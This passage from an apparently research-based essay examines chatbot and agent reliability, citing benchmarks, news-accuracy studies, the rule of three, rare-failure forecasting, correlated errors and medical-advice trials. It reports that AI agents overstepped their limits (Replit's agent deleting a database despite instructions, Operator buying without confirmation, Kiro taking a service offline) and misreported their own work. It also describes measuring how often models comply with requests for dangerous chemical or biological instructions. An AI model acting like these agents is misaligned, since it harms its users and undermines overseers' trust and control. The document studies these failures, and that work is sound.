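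The finding about slow progress is based on two sets of tasks, with one software set-up for each, and it doesn't cover models released since mid-2026. The airline test is also too small to provide much information about rare disasters. It has 130 runs, five for each of 26 tasks, so a violation that occurs in one run in 1,000 has about an 88% chance of never appearing.

One objection to this approach is that reliability will come with capability, because a model that is always right is also consistent. Rabanser and colleagues agree that this is true of a perfect model, but reply that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks.

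### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

The objection should be strongest for easy questions, since the leading models answer almost all of them correctly. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer without special knowledge. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. Under the strictest measure, a model gets credit for a family only if it answers all four variants correctly on every try.

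The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Under the strict measure, they averaged 85.8%, with scores from 80.5% to 92.4%. Rojas (2026) reports in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* that the researchers work at Google but a competitor's model scored highest. Some of the drop is arithmetic, because a model that is right 97% of the time, with random errors, answers four questions in a row correctly only 89% of the time.

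When Kelly and colleagues gave credit for a family if a model succeeded at least once in four attempts, all five models scored 100%. The models evidently could solve every family but did not do so every time, so capability alone was not enough. The objection is still partly right, because on easy questions the more accurate models were also much steadier. The gap between the lenient and strict scores was under 20 percentage points for each of the top five models and as much as 80 points among the others. This difference between models matters to the public because free and paying users often get different models, as with Gemini.

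The error rates don't carry over directly to ordinary use because the exam consists of easy questions that are known to trip models up. The researchers kept a starting question only if at least one of five models available in spring 2026 got it wrong at least once in four tries. Of the wrong answers, 73% involved visual perception, and giving models more time to reason helped far less with images than with text. People who photograph a rash or a medicine label are therefore relying on one of the weaker abilities of these systems.

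### Error rates for news and search

News is one of the few everyday subjects with a large study of chatbot answers. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC had journalists from 22 broadcasters assess more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The study, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), covers 18 countries and 14 languages.

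The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Significant sourcing problems, such as attributing a false claim to a broadcaster that never made it, were the most common and appeared in 31% of answers. Gemini had them in 72% of its answers, while the EBU put every other assistant below 25%. If minor faults also count, 81% of answers had a problem, according to ASIS, an association of security professionals. For questions about BBC news, the share of answers with significant problems had fallen from 51% in a BBC study published in February 2025 to 37%. The companies have replaced their models since then, so none of these figures is a current error rate.

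More recently, the start-up Oumi tested Google's AI Overviews. It collected the summaries and the pages they cited in late 2025 and again in early 2026. It used AI models to judge whether each summary was correct and whether the cited pages supported it, and checked by hand how accurate these judges were. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that the test covered 4,326 searches and that the summaries' accuracy rose from 85% to 91% when Google moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. Google said the study had "serious holes".

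Over the same period, the share of correct summaries that readers could not verify from the linked pages rose from 37% to 56%. As a result, the share of all summaries that were both correct and verifiable fell from about 54% to 40%. Links help search users decide whether to rely on an answer, roughly as a confidence score helps an engineer, so by that standard the summaries became less predictable even though they became more accurate.

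The EBU's 45% and Oumi's 9% measure different things. The journalists counted a misattributed source as a failure even if the facts were right, whereas Oumi counted support from sources separately. Anyone who writes "no more than 5% errors" into a requirement first has to decide what counts as an error.

### Assistants that buy, book and delete

A wrong answer usually does harm only when someone acts on it. Rabanser and colleagues describe a case in which Air Canada's chatbot told a customer he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. He bought a full-price ticket to a family funeral, and the airline then refused him the refund. A tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay damages. The customer could have checked the policy before he paid, although he had little reason to, and money could largely make up for the mistake.

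An assistant that acts for the user can take an action before the user has a chance to check it. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites for people, made a purchase without the user's confirmation. In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a company founder's live database, although the founder had told it not to make changes.

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts 695 publicly reported incidents into 12 kinds of failure. All 12 occurred both when users were involved at every step and when the agent worked largely alone, but what people could do about them differed. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot declared its love for a journalist in 2023, he could close the window. When Replit's agent deleted a founder's database, the founder learned of it only afterwards. Amazon's coding agent Kiro took a cloud service offline in mainland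 China for about thirteen hours, cutting off people who had never used the agent.

The study's databases collect cases that drew public attention, so they can't be used to measure how often agents fail. But the cases show that the same model can be tolerable in one product and dangerous in another, depending on how much it does before a person can intervene.

Providers can't rely on users to catch the worst failures either. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) used 163,487 Reddit posts to identify 23 ways agents fail people who delegate work to them, including exceeding their authority and misreporting what they did. The researchers then questioned 73 experienced users, who judged the more severe failures harder to notice. Participants who had never experienced a failure also thought it less noticeable than those who had. Most of the Reddit communities were about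 programming or building AI systems, so the general public would probably notice even less. A provider that measures reliability by counting complaints may therefore miss many of the most severe failures.

Providers can make failures less severe without making the model more accurate. Suppose an assistant wrongly deletes a file in one task in 1,000. If the product keeps deleted files for 30 days and users recover 95% of the wrongly deleted ones, permanent losses fall to one in 20,000 tasks. That recovery rate depends on users noticing the loss within 30 days. For actions that no one can reverse, such as buying a non-refundable ticket, the product needs a safeguard before the action. For example, it could show the user the date and price and wait for approval.

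### One task and any task

Reliability engineers traditionally define reliability as the probability that a system performs its intended function without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues say this definition requires a clear idea of what counts as failure, a known pattern of demands and a bounded set of conditions. The maker of mammogram software can get all three from the software's statement of purpose. Nobody has settled any of them for an open-ended agent, so Rabanser and colleagues offer their measures as a working substitute.

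The four dimensions therefore lead to quite different demands on the mammogram software and on a public chatbot.

| Dimension | Mammogram software | Public chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| **Consistency** | Marks the same spots whenever it reads the same image | Gives advice of the same urgency whenever someone describes the same symptoms |
| **Robustness** | Works equally well on the four makes of X-ray machine | Works equally well across wordings, languages and photographs that no one listed in advance |
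| **Predictability** | Warns the radiologist about images it reads poorly, such as those with implants | Warns a layperson about a doubtful answer in terms she can act on |
| **Severity** | Relies partly on the radiologist, who looks at every image herself | Has to limit the damage itself, because often nobody else checks |

Consistency is the one dimension of reliability that some users don't want. Someone who asks five times for a name for her cat probably wants five different names. Rabanser and colleagues agree that variety is useful in brainstorming, and they let developers give consistency less weight or drop it for such tools. Developers can also adjust the "temperature", a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is.

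A reliability requirement for a public chatbot has to say what must stay the same in each kind of use, because people use the same chatbot for brainstorming and for questions about chest pain. A bedtime story can have a new plot every night as long as it remains suitable for a small child. An answer to a question about chest pain that spreads to the jaw can vary in wording, but it should always tell the person to get urgent help. A tester can ask that question 1,000 times and count the answers that leave out this advice.

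Providers can't guarantee consistent advice just by lowering a model's temperature. Rabanser and colleagues set it to zero wherever the model allowed, and the agents still succeeded on some runs of a task and failed on others. Rounding in the computer's arithmetic and the number of other requests a server is handling can both change the output, and users can't control either.

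## Why small failure rates matter at public scale

A provider that can't make a model answer the same way every time can still try to make bad answers rare. How many failures remain depends on how often people use the product. Suppose a hospital tool and a public chatbot both fail in one use per million. If hospital staff use the tool 50,000 times a year, it fails about once in 20 years. If 1.2 billion people each use the chatbot once a week, it fails about 1,200 times a week.

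### Rate times volume

The expected number of failures is the failure rate multiplied by the number of uses. If each use fails independently with probability p, the chance of at least one failure in n uses is

1 − (1 − p)^n ≈ 1 − e^(−np)

The hospital therefore has about a 5% chance of a failure in any year and a 63% chance over 20 years. It could easily use the tool for 20 years without a failure and conclude that it never fails. The chatbot is practically certain to fail within an hour. To fail only once in 20 years on average, it would need a failure rate of about one in 1.25 trillion uses.

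Aviation has long had requirements of this kind. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses the usual limit for civil airliners, fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. Even at that rate, in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, a system that just meets the limit has about a 10% chance of failing catastrophically at least once, and each aircraft has many such systems.

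### The unit of a failure rate

A failure limit of "one in a million" means little without a unit. Suppose each of the chatbot's 1.2 billion weekly users has two conversations a week, each with five messages, and one bad answer in 100 harms someone. With these invented figures, a limit of one in a million allows very different amounts of failure depending on the unit.

| One in a million of what | Bad answers a week | People harmed a week |
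|---|---|---|
| Messages get a bad answer | 12,000 | 120 |
| Conversations contain a bad answer | 2,400 | 24 |
| Weekly users get a bad answer | 1,200 | 12 |
| Weekly users suffer harm | 120,000 | 1,200 |

A limit on the number of people harmed is closest to what the public cares about, but it allows by far the most bad answers here, and the provider rarely learns of the harm. A limit on bad answers is easier to check from transcripts, but someone then has to estimate how often a bad answer leads to harm.

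A failure rate calculated across all users can also hide a risk concentrated in one group. Suppose all 1,200 weekly failures are bad answers about chest pain, and 12 million people ask about chest pain that week. The rate is one in a million for all users but one in 10,000 for those who ask. A provider could lower the overall rate by attracting more users who ask about other subjects, without improving its health answers.

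The period over which risk is measured also matters. For someone who uses the product every week, a weekly risk of one in a million adds up to about one in 19,000 over a year.

### The rule of three

Showing that a failure is rare takes many trials, even if none of them fails. Suppose a tester runs n independent trials without a failure. If the true failure rate were p, the chance of such a clean result would be (1 − p)^n. The tester can claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below p once that chance has fallen to 5%:

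(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is very close to −p. The tester therefore needs about

n ≈ 3 / p

This is the rule of three. Testing against a limit of one failure in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials with no failures, and a limit of one in a million takes about 3 million. The number of trials needed rises to about 4.7/p if one trial fails and about 6.3/p if two fail. In the earlier example of the tool that summarises scan reports, two radiologists checked 5,000 reports against a limit of one omission in 1,000. The tool could omit one urgent finding and still pass at 95% confidence, but not two.

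For the chatbot, the main difficulty is checking the answers. A model can produce 3 million answers quickly, but if a doctor needs a minute to judge each one, checking them all takes 50,000 hours. That would take 25 doctors about a year, by which time the provider will have replaced the model.

An AI grader could do most of this work. If it wrongly flags one good answer in 1,000, doctors would have to review about 3,000 false alarms, which is manageable. Missed failures are a bigger problem. A grader that misses half of them at random doubles the number of trials needed, and if it always misses one kind of failure, no number of trials will reveal it.

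The trials must also resemble real use. Testing the chatbot on three million well-spelled questions from medical textbooks is a poor way to learn how it will answer a man who thinks the tightness in his chest is indigestion.

Once the chatbot is public, it gets enough use for even a rare bad answer to appear. At 1.2 billion uses a week, it reaches its first 3 million in about 25 minutes. By then, around three people may already have received the bad answer, and the provider won't know unless someone checks.

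### Limits on certifying aircraft software and driverless cars

Engineers faced this problem long before chatbots. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers flight software with a permitted failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour mission. Software that just meets this limit fails on average once every 10 billion hours. Testers would expect to wait more than a million years for a failure if they ran one copy, and 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once.

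Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also examined a shortcut in which programmers fix each bug they find and use the falling failure rate to predict how reliable the program will be after further fixes. They applied this method to data from six programs. Just finding the last bug that had to be removed would have taken between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for systems that receive inputs rarely and that testers can run much faster than real time. A chatbot partly fits this exception. It treats each conversation largely separately, so a provider can run millions of test conversations at once, whereas a tester cannot split ten hours of continuous flight into parallel tests. But Butler and Finelli also noted that testers have to check whether each output is correct, which often takes longer than producing it.

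Littlewood and Strigini asked what a period without failures says about the future. For an observer who starts with no information about the failure rate, the chance that a system which has run for time t₀ without failing will run for a further time t is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

The system therefore has a 50% chance of running for the same length of time again without a failure. By the same formula, a chatbot that has given 3 million good answers in a row has about one chance in 400 of getting through a week of 1.2 billion uses without a failure. Someone who already had good reasons to trust the system could be more optimistic, but most of their confidence would come from those reasons and little from the test.

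*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the research organisation RAND, applies similar arithmetic to driverless cars. In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in the United States. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars are no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death, which would take a fleet of 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Showing that the cars are 20% better than human drivers would take far longer, because some crashes will happen and the company would have to distinguish two similar rates.

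| Human drivers' rate per 100 million miles | Failure-free miles to show the cars are no worse | Miles to show the cars are 20% better |
|---|---|---|
| 1.09 deaths | 275 million | 11 billion |
| 77 reported injuries | 3.9 million | 161 million |
| 190 reported crashes | 1.6 million | 65 million |

The last column assumes that the cars really are 20% better and that the company wants an 80% chance of proving it. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises RAND and two companies for using the normal distribution (the bell curve), which is inaccurate when there are few crashes. The criticism doesn't affect the 275-million-mile figure, which Kalra and Paddock calculated with the exact formula behind the rule of three. For their larger figures, they used the normal distribution only where they expected more than 30 failures.

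Estimating a driverless car's crash rate takes far fewer miles of driving than estimating its rate of fatal crashes. A chatbot's provider can similarly count answers that fail to recommend urgent care when a user needs it, which are much more common than the deaths they might cause. These counts can be used to estimate the risk of death only if the relationship between the common event and the rare one is known. A driverless car might have fewer minor crashes than a human driver and still have more fatal ones.

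In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), a look back at their early paper, Littlewood and Strigini said they had set no fixed limit on how low a failure rate could be demonstrated. Some people had taken the paper to mean that nobody could demonstrate a rate below about one in 10,000 or 100,000. Faster computers had since made much longer simulated tests practical, but longer tests shifted the doubt to whether the test set-up and the means of judging the outputs could be trusted.

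### Forecasting failures that a test does not produce

The rule of three treats every answer as either a success or a failure. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from each test question by measuring how close the model comes to failing.

Suppose a model refuses a dangerous request 9,999 times in 10,000 and complies once. A tester who asks once will almost certainly record a refusal. Jones and colleagues instead measure the probability of the bad output, here 0.0001, which they call the query's elicitation probability. They can estimate it by asking many times. For a specific output, they can calculate it from the probabilities the model assigns to each successive word, which takes much less computation.

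Most queries have a tiny elicitation probability, and much of the risk comes from the few with the largest. As people send more queries, they are more likely to hit on one that works unusually well. Jones and colleagues therefore forecast Q(n), the elicitation probability that only one query in n reaches. They first convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

A higher probability gives a higher score. Extreme value theory, the statistics of record events such as the worst flood in a century, suggests that for many distributions the highest scores follow a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of how rare they are:

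ln(1/n) = aψ + b

The researchers fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. They then extend the line to a larger n and convert the result back into a probability:

ψ(n) = −(ln n + b) / a

Q(n) = e^(−e^(−ψ(n)))

In practice, if p is the highest chance of a bad answer among a set of queries, −ln p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose one test query in 100 has at least a 0.01% chance of eliciting a bad answer, and one in 1,000 has at least a 0.1% chance. The value of −ln p has then fallen from 9.2 to 6.9, or by a quarter. If it falls by another quarter with each further tenfold increase, the worst of 10,000 queries should have about a 0.6% chance of eliciting a bad answer, and the worst of 100,000 about a 2% chance. A provider could forecast this from a test in which the model gave no bad answers.

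Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at the AI company Anthropic, tested the method on four Claude models, using requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used up to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they make a model look safer than it is.

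The forecasts missed by 1.7 powers of ten on average. If 72% of them missed by at most one power of ten, the rest must have missed by at least 3.5 on average. Misses this large involve very small probabilities, where even a large relative error changes the absolute risk little. But the researchers found that over many queries, the chance of at least one harmful output could be high even when no single query was likely to produce one.

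The researchers also tested ordinary, non-hostile use. They wrote 100,000 sets of instructions that turned a model into an assistant for sales, medicine and other fields, then gave it multiple-choice questions about matters such as gaining power or avoiding shutdown. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by an average of 0.05. A model may behave differently in an open conversation than on such questions.

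The method can support forecasts for up to about 1,000 times as many queries as were tested, so a test of 1,000 queries can support a forecast for about a million. A million queries is less than 0.1% of a week's use at public scale. At the same ratio, a test of a million queries would support a forecast for about a billion. Jones and colleagues expect that forecasts could extend further, but they did not test this because checking a forecast for billions of queries would require running billions of queries.

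A provider could use the method for health advice by collecting 1,000 descriptions of chest pain, submitting each to the chatbot many times and measuring how often the answer leaves out advice to seek urgent care. The forecast would estimate how often the chatbot might omit that advice for the worst of a million descriptions, so the provider could correct the model before release. The descriptions would have to resemble those that people will send. One source is recorded conversations, which providers use in deployment simulation. Jones and colleagues did not test how well the method works when people's questions later change.

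Unlike the rule of three, the method gives no guarantee at a stated level of confidence, and it depends on the highest scores continuing along the same line. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice only when someone mentions a particular heart medicine, and no test query mentions it, the fault will not affect the ten highest scores.

### Collecting examples of rare behaviour

A forecast gives a developer the probability of a fault, but the developer also needs examples of the fault to fix it. If a behaviour occurs in one answer per 100,000, finding each example by ordinary sampling takes 100,000 answers on average. Researchers have tried to save effort by modifying a model so that it misbehaves more often, then studying what it produces. However, the modified model may misbehave in a different way from the original.

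In *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) measured this difference. They had a small open model answer each of 20 real user prompts 50 million times, for a billion answers in all, and searched the answers for seven easily recognised behaviours, such as swearing or including Chinese characters. This gave them genuine examples of behaviours with probabilities from about one in 100,000 to one in ten. They compared these examples with the output of modified models.

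No method reproduced the original model's failures accurately without using many resources. Instructing a model to misbehave took few resources, but the results stopped improving much after about 100,000 answers. Training the model on genuine examples gave better results, but only after about a million answers, most of them generated to find the examples. When the original model swore while explaining the phrase "get sandbagged", it usually gave a definition with a swear word in it. A model instructed to swear insulted the user instead. A developer who studied only the insults could fix a problem that users rarely have and miss the swearing in definitions.

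With faithful examples, researchers can also use a technique called importance sampling to estimate a failure rate without billions of trials. Suppose a modified model gives bad answers 10% of the time, and is 10,000 times more likely than the original model to give each of those answers. Each bad answer then counts as one ten-thousandth of a failure, so the original model's estimated failure rate is one in 100,000. Angell and colleagues used this technique in 2026 to estimate the probability of rare harmful outputs. Xun and colleagues found that the estimates were more accurate when the modified model's bad answers resembled the original's.

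The main test used short answers and behaviours that a simple text search can find. Every method did worse on two more complicated behaviours, encouraging a user to commit suicide and claiming to have a physical body. A dangerous omission in a health answer would probably be harder still for these methods, because a text search can't find missing advice.

### One mistake for every user

Multiplying the failure rate by the number of uses gives the average number of failures, but failures can also happen all at once. Suppose 1,000 doctors each see 100 patients with a certain symptom, and each doctor independently has a 1% chance of being wrong about what it means. On average, ten doctors are wrong and 1,000 of the 100,000 patients get bad advice. The actual number of patients who get bad advice will usually be between 400 and 1,600.

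Now suppose all 100,000 patients ask the same chatbot, which also has a 1% chance of being wrong about the symptom. On average, 1,000 patients still get bad advice, but there is a 99% chance that nobody does and a 1% chance that everybody does.

A patient who doubts one doctor can ask another, and the chance that both are wrong is one in 10,000. If a chatbot gives someone a wrong answer, a friend who asks the same chatbot will probably get the same answer. A provider can also introduce a mistake for all users in a day by updating the model. Doctors change their minds at different times, so a bad new idea reaches their patients slowly, and some colleagues will object to it.

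Creel and Hellman consider the ethics of this kind of uniformity in hiring and lending. If one employer rejects a good applicant for an arbitrary reason, such as the colour of her shoelaces, they argue that the arbitrariness alone does not wrong her. She can still apply elsewhere. But if every employer uses the same software, the same flaw shuts her out of every job. Exclusion from so much of working life is a serious harm that needs a justification, and an arbitrary flaw provides none. They recommend choosing at random among several models of similar accuracy, so that the errors fall on different people.

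The argument applies only partly to chatbots, because a bad answer doesn't prevent anyone from seeing a doctor. But someone whose dialect or way of describing pain is misinterpreted by the model may get worse answers every time, on every subject, while the average user notices nothing. Randomly assigning people to different models would spread these errors among users, but it would reduce their number only if the models were also more accurate. It would also be a poor idea for questions about chest pain if the provider knew that one model answered them better.

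Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that consulting a second company's chatbot reduces a person's risk less than people might expect. They compared how 71 models answered more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong answers. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when different companies had built them.

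Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, shows that any measure of how much of this agreement is excessive depends on what we assume independent models would do, and on which models and questions we include. Some wrong answers are more plausible than others, so even models with nothing in common might often give them. Littlewood and Strigini gave a similar explanation for why separately written programs fail together: some inputs are hard for every program. The reason for the agreement hardly matters to a user who wants a second opinion, because both chatbots give the same wrong answer.

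Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring, with each employer interviewing its top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers ranked applicants independently at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuited to the job, so the 20% is not an error rate. Kim and colleagues cite a reply by Peng and Garg, who argue that shared software can benefit applicants on average, because roughly as many people get jobs and those with several offers have more choice. But these benefits do little to help applicants whom every employer rejects.

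Individual organisations have little reason to avoid this uniformity. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes Kleinberg and Raghavan's result that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than less consistent, independent judgements would. Clinics that all recommend the most accurate chatbot may each be choosing sensibly, but together they expose all their patients to the same fault.

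### Fixing a shared fault

The strongest argument for a single shared model is that its provider can fix a fault for everyone at once. Correcting a mistaken belief among 1,000 doctors takes years of articles and training courses, and some doctors will never hear of the correction, whereas a provider can change the model overnight. A fault that gives bad advice to 1,200 people a week would affect 62,400 people in a year, but only 1,200 if the provider removes it after a week.

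This advantage depends on how soon the provider learns of the fault, and complaints are an unreliable way to find out. The correction also does not help people who have already acted on the bad advice.

A correction can also create new faults, and in a shared model these reach everyone as quickly as a good fix would. Littlewood and Strigini warned that there is no limit to how much a bad fix can reduce a program's reliability, and that the only way to become confident in a fix is to run the program for a long time afterwards without a failure.

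Checking that the original fault is gone may be fairly easy. If the provider knows which question triggers it, and the old model failed on that question one time in 100, about 300 clean answers are enough to show with 95% confidence that the new model does better. Showing that the change has not introduced another failure that occurs once per million uses takes another 3 million trials.

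## When the user is not trained

Three million test answers without an error would show that a model rarely replies badly to the messages in the test. They would not show what happens when a person leaves something out of a message or misreads a good reply, because the tester counts only what the model wrote. For the man with the tight chest, what he leaves out or misreads may matter more than the model's error rate. This suggests that the safety of a public system depends on the user and the system together, so no test of the system alone can establish it. If so, some models that do well when tested alone should do badly when ordinary people use them.

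### What specialised systems expect of an operator

The maker of the mammogram software can assume that its user is a radiologist with years of training, who knows which images the software should get and what a mark on one of them means. Her instructions include a warning about implants. She also has the authority to overrule the software, and usually a colleague to ask if she is unsure. These assumptions belong in the safety case, and the maker can test them by having radiologists read images with the software.

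Someone using a chatbot at home has had no training and has read no instructions. In one respect they have more authority than a radiologist, since nobody can make them follow the chatbot's advice. But they asked because they didn't know the answer, so they have little basis for overruling the chatbot.

Training doesn't guarantee a good result either. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI help than without it, and another in which a language model improved doctors' diagnoses only marginally. In both studies the AI system did better alone. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) describes an experiment in which 46 licensed doctors made 736 decisions with a model's help. Their invitation did not mention that the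 model would sometimes be wrong. The doctors became more accurate overall but relied on some of the model's wrong answers.

Specialised systems therefore depend on their operators too, but their makers know who the operators are and can measure how well they do.

### A trial with 1,298 members of the public

Bean's team, led from the University of Oxford, made the same kind of measurement for chatbots. They recruited 1,298 adults in the UK, in groups that resembled the national population. Each participant read one or two of ten short medical stories, written as if they were happening to the reader, and then said which healthcare service they needed and which medical conditions they had considered in deciding.

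For the first question, participants chose among five levels of care, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. Three doctors revised the stories until they agreed on the right level for each. Four other doctors listed the conditions a good answer might name. The stories contained irrelevant details, so participants had to work out which facts mattered.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups used a chatbot running on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was a search engine or a site they trusted, such as the National Health Service's. Each group supplied 600 answers. The researchers also gave the full stories directly to the models.

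| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| **Models alone, on average** | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| **People using the models** | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

The control group chose the right level of care about as often as the chatbot users, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. If a third of chatbot users named one, about 47% of the control group would have done so.

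The sharp fall from 94.9% to under 34.5% was in naming diseases, but a person's safety depends more on deciding where to go for care. On that decision, the models alone were wrong more than 40% of the time, and the gap between them and their users was much smaller. People in all four groups, including the control group, tended to underestimate how urgent their case was.

Some of the fall could be because the participants, who earned £2.25 and weren't ill, had little reason to write out every condition the chatbot had mentioned. But people in the control group were paid the same and weren't ill either, and they still named relevant conditions more often.

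### Where the information was lost

The transcripts show that some of the loss happened during the conversation and some after it. A relevant condition came up in 65.7% of conversations with GPT-4o, 67.0% with Llama 3 and 73.2% with Command R+. In 100 typical cases, then, the models could name a relevant condition in about 95 when given all the details, but did so in only about 69 when a participant described the case. The participant then named one in fewer than 35. At most half of the people whose conversation included a relevant condition put one in their answer.

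Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely to see what was wrong with the information participants gave the model. In 16 of them, the first message gave only part of the necessary information. In seven of those 16, the participant mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. Some people asked narrow questions such as "Could this be related to stress?", which left the model little room to suggest anything else. One participant seems to have withheld facts on purpose to check the model's suggestions against them.

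Participants had difficulty choosing among the models' suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were right. Participants' final lists averaged 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were right. They would have done nearly as well by picking from the models' suggestions at random. When asked to justify a choice, one participant wrote that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

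The models also made mistakes. Two participants described a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One was correctly advised to seek emergency care, and the other was advised to lie down in a dark room. In another conversation, the model gave someone in Britain part of an American phone number and then Australia's emergency number. So it would be unfair to blame the whole gap on careless users. Doctors also see patients who don't know which symptoms matter, and asking about them is part of a doctor's job.

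These losses limit what a better model can achieve by itself. If the models had named a relevant condition in every story instead of 94.9% of them, and nothing else had changed, the users' score would have risen from 34.5% to about 36%.

### Why exams and simulated patients missed it

Developers usually check a model's medical knowledge with exam questions. Bean's team took 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a widely used set based on medical licensing exams, and compared each model's score on them with its users' results. The two were largely unrelated. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the exam questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of its users got the matching story right.

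An exam question states the relevant facts in medical language, and nobody has to act on the answer. It therefore tests only whether the AI system can get from those facts to the right answer, which is the one step in the conversation that already worked well.

Having a second language model play the patient is cheaper than recruiting people. The researchers tried this too, instructing the model to act as someone with no medical knowledge and describe the symptoms in everyday words. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right level of care 57.3% of the time, both well above the human results.

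The simulated patients were also much too uniform. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and story, all ten chose the right level of care or all ten chose the wrong one. Their results also poorly predicted which stories real people would find hard. When simulated patients did ten percentage points better on one story than on another, real participants did only about two to three points better at choosing the level of care. For naming conditions, the two groups' results were unrelated. A simulated patient probably reads every line of the reply and answers every question, while a worried person may not.

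### What newer models change

The participants used the chatbots between August and October 2024, and all three models are now old. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks, but were unsure whether people using them would do better.

*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) describes a later trial with real patients, which ran in the Google Health app from November 2025 to May 2026. It compared a chatbot that had minimal instructions with two AI agents designed to prepare patients for a medical appointment. Because all participants had an upcoming appointment and an AI system to help them, the trial can't show whether a person at home makes a better decision about seeking care with a chatbot than without one.

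Tests without human users can still show whether newer models have become better at drawing out missing facts. In *CARE-BENCH* (2026), Hua, Na and Ayubcha rebuilt 500 cases from recorded medical consultations and questions, and revealed each patient's information in up to three stages. They tested 11 models on 123 of the cases, asking at each stage what the model would have the patient do next. When the right step was to ask for more information before recommending anything, only 19.0% of answers did so, or 33.5% when the models had a short instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented. More often, the models recommended a non-urgent appointment.

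The percentages are approximate because another AI model classified each answer by the action it communicated, and a length limit may have cut some answers short. The order of information in an answer also matters. The researchers give an example, not among the scored answers, of ChatGPT's reply to someone who wrote only of feeling dizzy. The reply included useful questions, but only at the end, after self-care advice and a long list of emergency signs. Someone who feels dizzy may act on the first paragraph and never reach the questions.

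For *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) wrote four realistic opening messages, including "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisning", and sent them in July 2026 to three models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Nine of the 12 first replies gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. When the researchers added a short instruction to ask the most important questions first, none of the 12 replies gave home-care advice that early.

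The instruction did less to improve the models' questions. The vomiting patient had diabetes and had skipped her insulin, which can be fatal. Only one of the three models' first replies included a question about long-term illness or medicines with the instruction, and none did without it. This was a small demonstration with one run per case, but it shows that a provider can change the order of a conversation fairly easily and the model can still miss the decisive fact.

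The models handled "chest hurt" best of the four openings. All three began with emergency warning signs and asked questions even without the instruction. The man with the tight chest might not benefit, because his message is about indigestion.

### ChatGPT Health and the 51.6% figure

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Within days, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested how well it judged urgency (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026). They wrote two versions of each of 30 scenarios, one with only symptoms and history and one that added measurements such as blood tests. Each of these 60 vignettes had 16 variants, which changed the patient's race or sex, included a friend or relative's comment on the symptoms, or added a barrier to care such as a lack of insurance. This produced 960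 answers.

For each vignette, ChatGPT Health had to choose A for monitoring at home, B for seeing a doctor within weeks, C for seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, or D for going to the emergency department now. Three doctors decided which letters were correct. The main results come from the half of the vignettes that had a single correct letter. ChatGPT Health chose correctly in 93.0% of B cases and 76.9% of C cases, but did badly on A and D cases. Its advice was too urgent in 64.8% of A cases, mostly by one level. In 51.6% of D cases, it advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to the emergency department.

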